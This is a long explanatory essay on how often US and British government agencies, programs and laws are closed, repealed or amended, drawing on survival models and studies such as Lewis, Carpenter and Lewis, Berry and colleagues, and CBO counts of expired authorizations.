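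Daepp and colleagues divided deaths by years lived, as in the calculation for Lewis's agencies, and got a death rate for listed companies of 5.8 percent a year, or 5.1 percent using only the years from 1975. Companies therefore died 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as agencies. They put the half-life of a listed company, the time it takes for half of a group to disappear, at about a decade, with estimates ranging from 7 to 12 years depending on the method. The 7-year estimate leaves out companies that were still alive when the data ended, which makes lifespans look too short. The 12-year estimate comes from the 5.8 percent rate, so it is the one to compare with the 18-year half-life of agencies.

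The company data have some of the same faults as the records of agencies. Very few companies in the database died before 1975, and every company already alive in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to survivorship bias in the older records, so they repeated the analysis starting from 1975. The data also miss many of the riskiest years, because a company enters only when it begins to report sales as a listed firm, which may be long after it opened for business.

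Apart from a lower risk in its first few years, a listed company seems about equally likely to die at any age, whereas an agency's risk falls after an early peak. This gives old agencies an advantage over old companies that the average death rates don't show.

Whether a merged company has died depends on how death is defined, as it does for a reorganized agency. A acquired company's staff and products may carry on under the buyer's name, much as the staff of a closed bureau may carry on in a new office. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 percent of the company deaths in the study, while bankruptcy accounts for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. Another 15 percent of the deaths were companies that dropped off the listings, which does not necessarily mean that they stopped doing business.

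If only bankruptcies and liquidations count as deaths, the rate for listed companies falls from 5.8 percent to just under 0.5 percent a year. That is close to the business failure rate that Kaufman used, 0.57 percent, and about 1.4 times the 0.33 percent rate for the government organizations he studied. The ratio between company and agency death rates is thus similar whether a broad rule or a narrow one applies to both. But applying Lewis's broad rule to agencies and the narrow rule to companies would make agencies seem to die eight times as fast as companies.

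Glor found that government organizations died somewhat faster than businesses, although comparing the company death rate with Lewis's rate for agencies suggests the opposite. She collected 33 studies of organizational mortality and kept 21 that she considered sound and typical. Death rates ran up to 1.29 percent a year in the public sector, compared with 0.92 percent for businesses and 0.50 percent for nonprofits.

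Her method can't support this comparison. It divides the share of organizations that died by the length of the study, and that length affects these figures more than the risk the organizations faced. In one of her studies, 897 of 1,017 Irish newspapers closed between 1800 and 1975, which is 88 percent over 175 years, or 0.5 percent a year. Even if every newspaper had closed within a week of its first issue, the result would have been only 0.57 percent, or 100 percent divided by 175. Lewis's study covers 51 years, so the same method gives it a higher rate, 1.2 percent, though a smaller share of his agencies closed.

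The range of businesses is also narrow, since four of the six business studies that Glor kept are about newspapers. Some of the studies she excluded suggest instead that businesses close more often than agencies. One covered about 155,000 new businesses in Munich and Upper Bavaria, most of them run by one person, and 65 percent closed in a little over nine years. At Lewis's average rate, about 30 percent of agencies would close in that time. Glor excluded the Bavarian businesses as untypical because they were so young and small, but this removed many short-lived firms from the comparison, much as Kaufman's two lists had left out short-lived agencies.

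## How often do programs, and the laws behind them, end?

When an agency closes, its programs often move to another agency, so the rate at which agencies close doesn't measure how much government work stops. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced 2,059 domestic programs that the US government created between 1971 and 2003. They recorded 197 deaths and 1,056 mutations, in which a program continued in another form.

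Their data cover 20,159 program-years, counted in the same way as agency-years. The yearly death rate is therefore

$$\frac{197}{20159}\approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 percent. Lewis's agencies died almost four times as fast, at 3.8 percent a year. If mutations count as well, the rate for programs rises to 6.2 percent:

$$\frac{197+1056}{20159}\approx 0.062$$

Lewis's rate lies between these two figures, as expected, because his rule counts some reorganizations as deaths and ignores others. The comparison is rough, since one agency may run dozens of programs. But it suggests that agencies seem to end more often than programs largely because researchers classify reorganizations differently.

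Only about one in ten of the programs Berry and colleagues tracked ended during their study. That share is a poor guide to how long programs last, because the average program was in the data for less than ten years.

Kevin Corder's earlier paper, *Are Federal Programs Immortal?* (2004), studied a narrower group: federal credit programs, which lend money or guarantee private loans. Enough of them had ended for him to estimate a hazard rate. A credit program's end date depends on which event the researcher picks, though, because a program can stop making loans and still have decades of old ones to collect.

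### The first ten years

Berry and colleagues estimate that in each of its first ten years, a program has about a 1 percent chance of ending and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or mutating. After that the risk falls. They expect about 15 percent of programs to end within 20 years. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, 18 percent would end in that time, so their figure implies a risk of about 0.6 percent a year in the second decade.

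The estimate for deaths and mutations together is harder to reconcile with the raw counts. A risk that starts at 4 to 5 percent and then falls should average less than 5 percent over all ages, but the counts give 6.2 percent. Repeated changes may explain the gap. A program that moved in 1980 and merged in 1990 would add two mutations to the total but only one first mutation.

Berry and colleagues also remark that one can expect every program to mutate or die within 20 years. Their own estimates don't support this. At 4.5 percent a year, the share of programs still unchanged after 20 years would be

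$$(1-0.045)^{20}\approx 0.40$$

At a yearly risk of 4 percent, 44 percent of programs would reach their twentieth year unchanged, and at 5 percent, 36 percent would. Both shares would be higher if the risk fell after the tenth year. Even at 6.2 percent, more than a quarter of programs would reach that point unchanged.

The remark seems to come from reading a cumulative hazard as a share. A cumulative hazard is the sum of the yearly risks, and twenty years at 5 percent add up to 100 percent. But the risk in the second year applies only to programs that got through the first year unchanged, and the pool keeps shrinking after that, so the share affected grows more slowly than the sum. If the cumulative hazard is *H*, the share left unchanged is approximately

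$$e^{-H}$$

and a cumulative hazard of 1 leaves about 37 percent of programs as they were. The 15 percent figure for deaths may contain the same slip, but at low risks it makes little difference. A cumulative hazard of 0.15 corresponds to a share of 14 percent.

In a Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that policies are vulnerable early on because they need time to build a constituency. He said they last when people come to depend on them, when firms make investments that would lose their value if the policy ended, and when opponents lose their base of support. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a summary of Berry and Howell's work, gives a similar explanation and adds that a program's own bureaucracy has time to grow and protect it. Both accounts are plausible, but a falling risk doesn't confirm them because, as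 with agencies, the rate would also fall if the weakest programs died first.

### Elections and money

A program's risk of ending depends a good deal on the balance of seats in Congress. Berry and colleagues found that the risk roughly doubled when the majority that had created the program later lost 10 percentage points in its share of seats, and fell by about 80 percent when that majority gained 10 points. Of 1,000 programs that would normally face a 1 percent risk, about 20 would end in a year after such a loss and about 2 in a year after such a gain. Even a hostile Congress therefore leaves nearly all of the programs it inherits in place in any one year.

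Program terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration, when Republicans had just won the Senate and gained 35 seats in the House, and again in the 1990s under a new conservative majority, UChicago News reports. *What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (Kasdin and McCann, 2022), which used White House budget data and a survey of budget officials, also found that changes in party control of Congress affected terminations.

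A program that avoids termination may still lose much of its funding. Berry and colleagues found that restructuring was associated with an average spending cut of 43 percent. The average doesn't show whether the cut or the restructuring came first, since Congress may merge a program to shrink it or because it has already shrunk. Either way, restructuring often changes much more than where a program is housed, so counting every restructured program as a survivor overstates how much of the government's work continues.

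Programs that keep their form change less. When the majority that enacted a program loses 10 percent of its seats, the growth rate of the program's spending falls by about 4 percent. UChicago News describes this as a 4 percent decline in spending itself, which would be a much larger effect.

How Congress pays for a program also seems to affect how likely it is to end. Kasdin (2018), in *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes*, compared three ways of spending federal money. Discretionary programs need a new appropriation every year. Permanent law requires entitlements such as Medicare to cover everyone who qualifies, so they continue even if Congress passes no appropriation. Tax breaks lower people's tax bills for doing certain things, such as buying an electric car. Kasdin told the Niskanen Center that discretionary programs were the most likely to end. Grants, health programs and science programs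 also ended sooner than others. This surprised him because researchers and patients need to plan ahead.

*The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, by contrast, finds that tax breaks are less durable than spending programs over time. The findings may conflict partly because of the comparison group, since including entitlements would make spending programs look more durable than discretionary programs alone. The dispute doesn't affect Kasdin's contrast between discretionary programs and entitlements. Discretionary programs need new funding each year, which gives their opponents a regular chance to stop them.

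### Programs that outlive their authorization

Many federal programs keep running after their authorization of appropriations expires. Lawmakers use these authorizations to tell Congress's appropriations committees how much money they have in mind for a program, often for a fixed number of years. When one expires, the enabling law, which creates the agency or program and sets out what it does, normally stays in force, and Congress can go on funding the program. Critics call programs with expired authorizations "zombie programs", a nickname that depends on confusing the two kinds of law.

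House and Senate rules restrict appropriations that lack a current authorization. Each chamber's presiding officer decides whether the restriction applies, on the advice of the parliamentarian. But Congress has often waived or suspended these rules, according to the Congressional Budget Office's latest annual count, *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026).

The number of expired authorizations has risen steadily. CBO (2020) counted 1,046 that had expired before fiscal year 2020, and by 2026 the number was 38 percent higher.

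| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Those that CBO could link to money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2025 | 1,326 | 457 | At least $500 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

News reports often treat CBO's whole list of expired authorizations as funded programs. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) reported that Congress funded 1,326 programs with expired authorizations in fiscal 2025, and that CBO could not determine how much money 869 of them received. CBO had linked only the other 457 to any appropriation. Some of the 869 may also have received money, because an agency can decide that a broad appropriation covers a purpose the text doesn't mention, but others may have received nothing for decades.

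The list doesn't count programs, either. To build it, CBO's analysts read each new law for authorizations with an end date, record them in a database, and search the year's appropriation acts for matching language. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) explains that the analysts combine many of the authorizations in large defense and water bills, but list both when they can't tell whether two authorizations overlap. They leave out permanent authorizations. CBO warns against treating small year-to-year changes as precise.

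The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, sees the expired authorizations as a failure of oversight. Its examples include the Presidential Election Campaign Fund, which holds more than $400 million and which no candidate has used since 2016. A lapse can mean that nobody has reviewed a program for years. When committees renew an authorization, they can ask whether the program works and rewrite its rules, and an appropriations bill is a poor substitute for that review.

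But an expired authorization is weak evidence that a program is unwanted, because Congress still has to vote for the money. Of the $516 billion that CBO linked to expired authorizations in 2024, $320 billion went to activities whose authorizations had lapsed more than a decade earlier. Congress had chosen to fund them year after year. Twenty-four laws accounted for $470 billion of the total. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas transmission, has a lapsed authorization, and RealClearInvestigations gives it as an example of a zombie program.

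Authorizations also expire routinely. Those due to lapse during fiscal 2024 were worth $892 billion, mostly for defense, which Congress normally reauthorizes every year. An authorization's end date thus works mainly as a reminder to the committees, while the deadline in a sunset review can end the agency itself. Committees may miss the date because they disagree over the details of a program that both parties want to keep.

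A lapsed authorization can stay on CBO's list long after the work has stopped, so the list doesn't show that programs never end. In 2024, CBO found no identifiable appropriation for 773 of the lapsed authorizations, and the oldest on the list had expired in 1980.

### How often Congress repeals a law

A limit on what people may do is usually a rule, not an organization, so it can disappear without any agency or program closing. Congress can repeal the rule or amend it until it has little force, and officials can stop enforcing it.

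Congress repeals a major law outright less than once a year on average. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. They include the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal statutes in the 1990s. Calculating a hazard rate, the chance that a major law still in force is repealed in a given year, would also require the number of major laws in force each year.

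Jordan Ragusa's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (LegBranch, 2015) describes what drives these repeals. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. Otherwise, party was the strongest influence. Repeals spiked when a united majority took power after a long time in the minority.

Party unity mattered more when a party had been out of power for a long time. The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in unity roughly triples the chance of repeal for a party in the position of the Republicans in 1995, who had long been out of power in the House, but makes no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade. This makes sense if a party returning to power finds many of its opponents' laws in force, while a party that has governed throughout has already had the chance to remove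 them.

In an earlier study, Ragusa used political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress first repealed any provision of each. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then declined, he reported in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). Programs are also most vulnerable in their first decade, though the risk for laws peaks at the end of it. Repeal was about 25 percent less likely while the parties shared control of the government, and about 20 percent less likely while the party that had passed the law kept a majority in at least one chamber.

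Large laws look fragile when the loss of one provision counts as a repeal. Ragusa estimated that the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, had about 1,300 provisions. His model gave a 52 to 69 percent chance that Congress would repeal some part of it within a two-year term, depending on who won the coming elections. He pointed out that the law's size accounted for most of that risk, and he thought full repeal was unlikely.

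The Republican campaign to repeal the whole Affordable Care Act failed in 2017, but Congress did remove some of its parts. Patashnik mentions the tax on expensive health plans and a board for controlling costs, which economists involved in the law's design had expected to do the most to hold down spending. Under Ragusa's rule, removing these parts counts as a repeal, while a researcher who counted only whole laws would record that the act survived.

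### Amendment, enforcement and expectations

Amending a law attracts less attention than repealing it, and may happen under different conditions. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant laws kept their original terms. Laws passed under divided government, or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically, were less durable than laws passed by strong, united coalitions. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a united majority can write a law that is hard to change later. In a later project, they again found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government.

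Ragusa found the reverse for repeal. Over a long enough period, laws passed under divided government were less likely to lose a provision. Patashnik cites a similar result from *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead's book on repeals. Among bills that pass with the same total number of votes, one supported by the whole majority party and nobody else is more likely to face repeal than one supported by half of each party.

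These findings can all be true because they concern different events. An amendment may strengthen a law as well as weaken it. After a compromise, both parties often want to adjust the law's terms but neither wants to repeal it. A law passed by one party alone may have cleaner terms, but it gives the other party a reason to repeal it. The studies also measure agreement differently, since Maltzman and Shipan look at who controlled the government and Patashnik's example concerns who voted for the bill. So support from both parties probably protects a restriction from repeal but may not protect its exact wording, which can matter a lot when the wording sets a threshold or lists exemptions.

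Loud opposition does not reliably predict that a law will be repealed. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures, all of them against far-reaching regulation. Only the drive against Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, succeeded. Removing the ban, which had been in the Constitution since 1919, required another amendment in 1933. The two drives that failed were the health care campaign and an effort by labor unions and their allies, who have tried since 1949 to overturn a clause of the Taft-Hartley Act that lets states pass "right-to-work" laws. The Democratic Party called for repealing all or part of that act in nine of its platforms between 1948 and 1980, but the clause is still law.

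A rule can also remain law but have little effect. Mayhew and Yan mention the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote because of race and which governments failed to enforce for generations. Congressional opponents of Prohibition had argued mainly that the government would not be able to get people to comply. Studies of repeal and amendment miss this kind of failure, much as counts of agencies miss the loss of an office's staff.

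It can also be hard to build support for restrictions. Patashnik expects trouble for policies that impose large, early losses on a particular group while spreading their benefits thinly. He also says that policies gain support when their benefits are visible. Social Security recipients can see what the program does for them in their daily lives, but it is much harder to build a broad coalition around public health regulations that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a great deal of good. A safety rule may impose noticeable costs on firms while providing benefits that the public doesn't notice.

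Expectations can add to the problem. Maltzman and Shipan point out that people who think Congress will soon rescind or revise a law have little reason to spend money on complying with it. A laboratory that expects a safety rule to last may buy equipment and train staff to meet it, and may then prefer that its competitors have to do the same. If it expects the rule to end soon, it will put off the expense and have less reason to defend the rule when Congress reconsiders it.

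## Does politics, failure or cost decide which agencies are closed, and when?

A program is more likely to end after the majority that created it loses seats. But politicians who close an agency usually say that it has failed or that the government needs to save money, and rarely that their opponents created it. Carpenter and Lewis name political opposition, failure and competition for scarce money as the main causes of termination.

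These causes are hard to separate, partly because people judge failure along party lines. In 1950 and 1951, Congress investigated the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, and both parties concluded that outsiders had influenced its loans. Lewis recounts that Democrats wanted to put the corporation under a single administrator, while Republicans called it part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it.

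### Presidents, majorities and wars

For each year of an agency's life, Lewis recorded whether the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when the agency opened. He did the same for the House majority. He also noted whether one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and whether the country was at war. He then fitted a Cox model, which assumes that each condition multiplies an agency's hazard rate by the same factor at every age:

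$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\cdots}$$

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard rate at age *t* when none of the conditions holds, and it can take any shape. Each *x* is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a condition with coefficient β multiplies the hazard rate by *e* to the power β. The coefficient for a president of the other party is 0.52, which gives a factor of about 1.68. Lewis reports an increase of about 67 percent.

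| Condition | Coefficient | Hazard rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| President of a different party from the one at creation | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| House majority of a different party | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| One party controls the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| War | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Republican president | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Agency designed to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |

All of these effects except the one for the House majority are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

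These factors apply to a small yearly risk of closure, 3.8 percent overall. A president of the other party was in office for about 46 percent of the agency-years. If nothing else differed, the overall rate would imply a yearly risk of about 2.9 percent under a president of the same party and 4.9 percent under one of the other party. Over eight years, about 21 percent of agencies would close in the first case and 33 percent in the second.

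An agency's risk of being closed is greatest when one party has replaced the other in both the White House and Congress. Lewis's second model includes an extra term for this situation. The four coefficients involved (0.41, −0.14, 0.56 and 0.75) sum to 1.58, so a full reversal multiplies the hazard rate by 4.9 compared with an agency under divided government where neither the presidency nor the House has changed party since its creation. Lewis reports an increase of 236 percent because he added percentages that the model multiplies. Compared with an agency whose creators' party still controls both the White House and Congress, the factor falls to 2.8, because unified government raises the risk in both cases.

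Agencies are easier to close under unified government because an agency usually needs only one powerful defender to survive. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, the agency's supporters are more likely to control one of them.

Even a hostile majority in Congress closes only some of the agencies it targets. In 1994, Republicans campaigned on closing three science agencies in the Interior Department, and they won control of Congress. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Survey, which dated from 1879, was the third target and survived. In the same years, President Clinton chose different agencies to close, and he oversaw the end of three in the Agriculture Department, including the Federal Grain Inspection Service.

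Lewis attributes the effect of war to the freedom Congress gives presidents to reorganize the government for mobilization. His war years are 1950–53, 1965–75 and 1991, so 11 of the 16 are from the Vietnam War. That period also included President Johnson's new antipoverty offices and several of President Nixon's reorganization plans. Some of the estimated effect of war may therefore come from domestic reorganization in those years.

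### Why programs show a different pattern

Berry and colleagues' program data conflict with these results. The president's party made no clear difference to whether a program ended, and divided government made programs more likely to end.

One likely reason is that presidents have more power over agencies than over programs. They could use reorganization plans and executive orders to close an agency and move its work elsewhere, which Lewis may record as a termination and Berry and colleagues as a mutation. Ending the program itself normally requires Congress to repeal a law or withhold money. A president's hostility would then show up mainly in the agency data.

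The two studies also cover different periods. Lewis's data begin in 1946, while the program data run from 1971 to 2003, when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers only during Jimmy Carter's term, Clinton's first two years and parts of George W. Bush's first term. Program deaths jumped in 1981 and the mid-1990s, both times under divided government. These jumps could make divided government seem to raise the risk of termination, even if the real cause was the arrival of a conservative majority in one or both chambers. Comparing agencies and programs over the same years would help settle the question.

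### How rare failures add up

Carpenter and Lewis built a mathematical model to explain how failure leads to closure. In the model, a politician has created an agency and doesn't yet know how well it will work. The agency can hurt her by defecting, which means deliberately acting against her wishes, or by failing at a task they both wanted done. She rarely sees either happen because most of what the agency does goes unreported, although journalists and constituents report its troubles far more often than its successes.

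The model treats defections and failures as Poisson processes, which means that they happen at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. If an agency has α such events a year on average, the chance of exactly *k* events in *t* years is

$$\frac{e^{-\alpha t}(\alpha t)^k}{k!}$$

An agency that averages one event a year has a 37 percent chance of having none in its first year, while an agency that averages one every four years has a 22 percent chance of having at least one in that year. A single year's record is therefore weak evidence of an agency's quality.

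Each event costs the politician a random amount. She adds up the losses so far, *Z*(*t*), and subtracts what an average agency would have cost her by the same age:

$$S(t)=z_0+Z(t)-\lambda_{pop}\,t$$

Here *z*₀ is the starting value and λ*pop* is the average agency's yearly loss. *S*(*t*) works as a running score. It jumps after each bad event and drifts down during quiet periods. The best rule for the politician is to close the agency the first time its score passes a barrier:

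$$\eta^*=\frac{\alpha}{p(\lambda_{pop}\,p-\alpha)}+C_{term}$$

*C*term is the cost of closing the agency, and *p* is the reciprocal of the average cost of a defection plus the reciprocal of the average cost of a failure. The rule applies when α is smaller than λ*pop* times *p*, so the first term is always positive and the barrier is higher than the cost of closing. The difference is the value of waiting, which exists because closing an agency is very hard to reverse and a bad run may turn out to be bad luck.

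Suppose that each defection or failure costs 1 unit on average, so *p* is 2. The average agency has one event every two years, which makes both α and λ*pop* equal to 0.5. Closing the agency costs 2 units. Then

$$\eta^*=\frac{0.5}{2(0.5\times 2-0.5)}+2=2.5$$

Suppose an agency starts at zero and has three failures, costing 1 unit at the end of its second year, 2 at the end of its third and 2 at the end of its fourth. Its score after each failure is 0, 1.5 and 3, and the politician closes it after the third. A second agency has ten clean years, which lower its score to −5, and then a disaster costing 6 units. Its score rises only to 1, so it survives, although the disaster cost more than the first agency's three failures together. The same disaster at the end of its first year would have closed it.

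The model has a single politician and ignores the bargaining needed to pass a law. She can't restructure the agency or replace its head, and the agency can't learn to make fewer mistakes. The rule is also inconsistent, because the barrier depends on α, the agency's own rate of trouble, which the politician is supposed to be finding out. The example above avoids this by having her use the average agency's rate.

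### When the risk is highest

The model predicts that a new agency's hazard rate starts at zero because the politician has no evidence against it. The rate rises as bad agencies build up losses, then falls as good agencies come to make up most of the survivors. Some agencies never reach the barrier and last indefinitely.

Downs's argument implies that an agency is most likely to be closed when it is new, and that the risk falls steadily as it gains supporters. Theories that stress how carefully politicians protect the agencies they create imply instead that an agency is safest at first and becomes more exposed as the coalition behind it breaks up.

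Carpenter and Lewis tested these predictions on the cleaned version of Lewis's data. The raw hazard rate peaked at about five years. They also fitted a log-logistic model, in which the hazard rises and then falls if a shape parameter is below 1, and falls steadily if it is above 1. They estimated the parameter at 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which favors the rise and fall. This model and a similar one put the peak somewhere between 5 and 12 years. The article's summary gives five years, but its conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate.

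A more flexible test weakens the case for a long early rise in the risk of closure. Carpenter and Lewis estimated a separate risk for each of an agency's first 20 years. The odds of closing were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but they were already that high in the second year. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and fifth years about 10 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. The later decline has better support, since the risk in years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16 was significantly below the fifth-year level.

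The data count against a slow rise in risk over an agency's whole life, and they give some evidence against Downs's claim about birth. They don't clearly show several years of gradual learning. Agencies could also be safe in their first year simply because organizing a closure takes time.

A rise and fall wouldn't prove that politicians learn from failures, either. Carpenter and Lewis point out that the same pattern could appear if an agency's original coalition weakened before the agency gained new supporters. They controlled for changes in party control, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their model also implies that closures should come soon after visible failures or defections. They did not test this but suggested doing so with data on scandals, hearings and news reports. The end of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board after the savings and loan crisis fits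 the prediction, but one case can't show how often failures lead to closure.

### Do deficits protect agencies?

Carpenter and Lewis predicted that governments would close fewer agencies when deficits are high, even though governments nearly always defend closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance and moving costs and may have to buy off the agency's allies with spending elsewhere. A government short of money is less able to afford this. In the example above, if the cost of closing rises from 2 to 4, the barrier rises to 4.5 and the agency with three failures survives.

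The savings may also be small if the work continues. In 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programs would continue anyway. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier Reagan administration plan, which had found savings of only $3.5 million, from eliminating the secretary's office and staff. She had an interest in keeping the department, but her argument matches the general finding that functions outlast agencies.

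The main results support the prediction. Larger deficits went with fewer closures. The hazard rate of closure was about 50 percent higher when the federal budget balance was better by one standard deviation, about $102 billion in 1995 dollars.

This finding is fragile, because surpluses may encourage governments to build large new agencies that absorb older ones. Creating the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, ended four other law enforcement bodies. When Carpenter and Lewis added the number of new agencies created each year to their Cox model, the effect of the budget balance shrank to about a quarter and lost statistical significance. In two other models it came closer to significance.

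In the same model, each additional new agency raised existing agencies' hazard rate of closure by about 8 percent. Lewis had earlier found that closures were less common when the number of agencies was growing, but he measured growth as creations minus closures, which automatically falls when closures rise. The later result is therefore more informative, and it suggests that many agencies close because governments are creating replacements for them.

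Carpenter and Lewis were surprised to find that each extra percentage point of unemployment raised an agency's risk of being closed at any given time by about 21 percent. Recessions increase both unemployment and deficits, and by their main estimates the two effects can nearly cancel. A recession that added two points to unemployment and $100 billion to the deficit would leave an agency's risk almost unchanged. The American evidence thus gives little support to the idea that deficits cause closures, but it doesn't firmly establish that deficits prevent them.

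### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

Britain offers a more direct test of whether performance matters, because ministers set published targets for many agencies. From 1988 the government moved much of its work into executive agencies, which run services such as land registration. Each is part of a department but has its own chief executive, who is personally accountable for its results. Setting one up takes no new law, and ministers can dissolve it or merge it with another. Departments review each agency's framework every five years and may ask whether the agency should continue.

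These agencies have often been short-lived. James, Moseley and colleagues (2011), in *Agencification in the UK*, counted 217 that opened between 1988 and 2010 and about 131 that ended. Of those that ended, 37 percent merged with other bodies to form a new agency, and 26 percent passed their functions to a department or another public body. Another 18 percent changed their organizational form, 12 percent were privatized and 5 percent were replaced by new agencies. The functions disappeared in only 2 percent of cases, or about three agencies.

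*The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) used survival models to study executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that "politics trumps performance". To make their mark, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others. Even if ministers intended closures to improve performance, the replacement agencies performed no better on average. Agencies that depended less on money from the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

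This is strong evidence that routine performance does not decide which agencies survive, but weaker evidence against the learning model, which concerns rare and damaging failures. An agency could meet every target for processing times and still cause a scandal, or miss several targets without anyone outside the department noticing. Ministers may also hold the chief executive responsible for missed targets rather than close the agency.

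Some British closures follow public failures. Parliament set up the Office of the National Lottery in 1993 to license and regulate the lottery's operator, and dissatisfaction with how the lottery was run soon grew. A parliamentary committee criticized the office's director-general in 1997, and he resigned in early 1998 after a libel case between two companies that had competed for the lottery license. That April, the new Labour government announced that a commission would replace the office. Labour also had political reasons for the change, since it wanted a stronger regulator and favored a nonprofit operator.

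The Institute for Government, a British think tank, concluded that ministers had often closed agencies for the wrong reasons or without understanding what the agencies did, according to Civil Service World's *Disruptive and damaging to morale*. Its examples include the Audit Commission, Public Health England and the UK Border Agency.

### Why a change of party mattered less in Britain

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, did not find that a change of party was especially dangerous for British agencies, even though a British government with a majority in Parliament faces fewer obstacles than an American president, who may need the agreement of a Congress controlled by the other party.

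They studied 723 public bodies at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, including regulators, advisory committees, tribunals and state-owned companies, but not executive agencies. Since Britain has no official list of closed bodies, they looked for names that were missing from government directories for two years in a row, then checked each case against parliamentary debates and news reports. They counted mergers and replacements as terminations because a new organization has to rebuild its reputation even if its task is unchanged.

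The British data contain 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years, or about 7.4 percent a year. That is nearly twice Lewis's rate, but the comparison is loose because advisory bodies, which Lewis excluded, account for almost half of the British agency-years.

Greasley and Hanretty measured political change with scores that place each government on a left–right scale according to its budget speeches. A larger distance between the current government and the one that created an agency made almost no difference to the risk of closure. The estimated hazard ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in distance was 1.001 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.89 to 1.12), so large effects like those in Lewis's data look unlikely. However, a one-standard-deviation shift to the right in the current government's own position raised the risk by about 19 percent at average levels of debt.

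The period contains only one change of governing party, in 1997, so it provides limited evidence about party turnover. But O'Leary (2015) also found no significant effect of turnover on which public bodies a new coalition government chose to abolish or merge in 2010, after 13 years of Labour rule.

These results are compatible with James and colleagues' because a minister can want to undo a predecessor's work even when both belong to the same party. Ministers also have more direct control over executive agencies than over bodies that Parliament or an earlier government deliberately placed at a distance from them. Closures can also attract cross-party support. Diamond reports in *A bonfire of the quangos* that former Conservative health secretaries praised Health Secretary Wes Streeting's 2025 decision to abolish NHS England, the body that ran the health service in England.

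Greasley and Hanretty suggest several other explanations. British governments may not design agencies to entrench their own policies, or agencies may adapt enough to satisfy a new government. The parties may also hold back because each expects the other to retaliate when it returns to power. Parliamentary government alone may not account for the result, since Sweden is also parliamentary. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in the Swedish executive administration from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments there often reorganize agencies to remove protections their predecessors put in place.

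In Greasley and Hanretty's British model, the effect of government debt on closures depends on an agency's age, although they summarize the finding by saying that heavily indebted governments close more agencies. For an average government, higher debt raises the risk of closure only for agencies in about their third to seventh years, and lowers it for younger and older ones. Their coefficients imply that the increase is largest at about five years, when debt higher by one standard deviation (5 percent of GDP) raises the risk by only about 6 percent. The effect also varies with the party in power. At age five, the same rise in debt would increase the risk by about 20 percent under a left-wing government and reduce it by about 6 percent under a right-wing one.

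An agency's purpose made more difference to its risk of closure than debt or party did. Greasley and Hanretty sorted the bodies by the main reason for creating them. Regulators faced about half the yearly risk of bodies that represented groups such as consumers (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.75 times the risk). Bodies meant to supply expert advice or keep decisions fair faced about three-quarters of the risk of the representative bodies, but these differences were not statistically significant at the usual level. The sorting required judgment, and they initially agreed on 76 percent of cases.

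Their explanation is that closing a regulator damages a government's credibility. Companies invest partly because they expect the rules to stay the same, and the public may trust an independent body more than a minister. For example, Britain created the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after a decade of food scares had weakened confidence in the agriculture ministry, which both promoted farming and oversaw food safety. Press reports in 2010 suggested that a new government was considering abolishing the agency. It survived, but ministers took back its responsibility for food labeling and for checking that foods were genuine. When ready meals sold as beef were later found to contain horse meat, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes.

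## Does the way an agency is set up protect it?

An agency's founders choose its legal basis, structure and first budget, though not who wins later elections. In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute had about half the hazard rate of termination of those created by executive action (a coefficient of −0.73, or a factor of 0.48). A statutory agency is legally harder to close, and it can look for defenders on both the committees that authorize programs and those that fund them. An agency created by executive order can usually look only to the funding committees.

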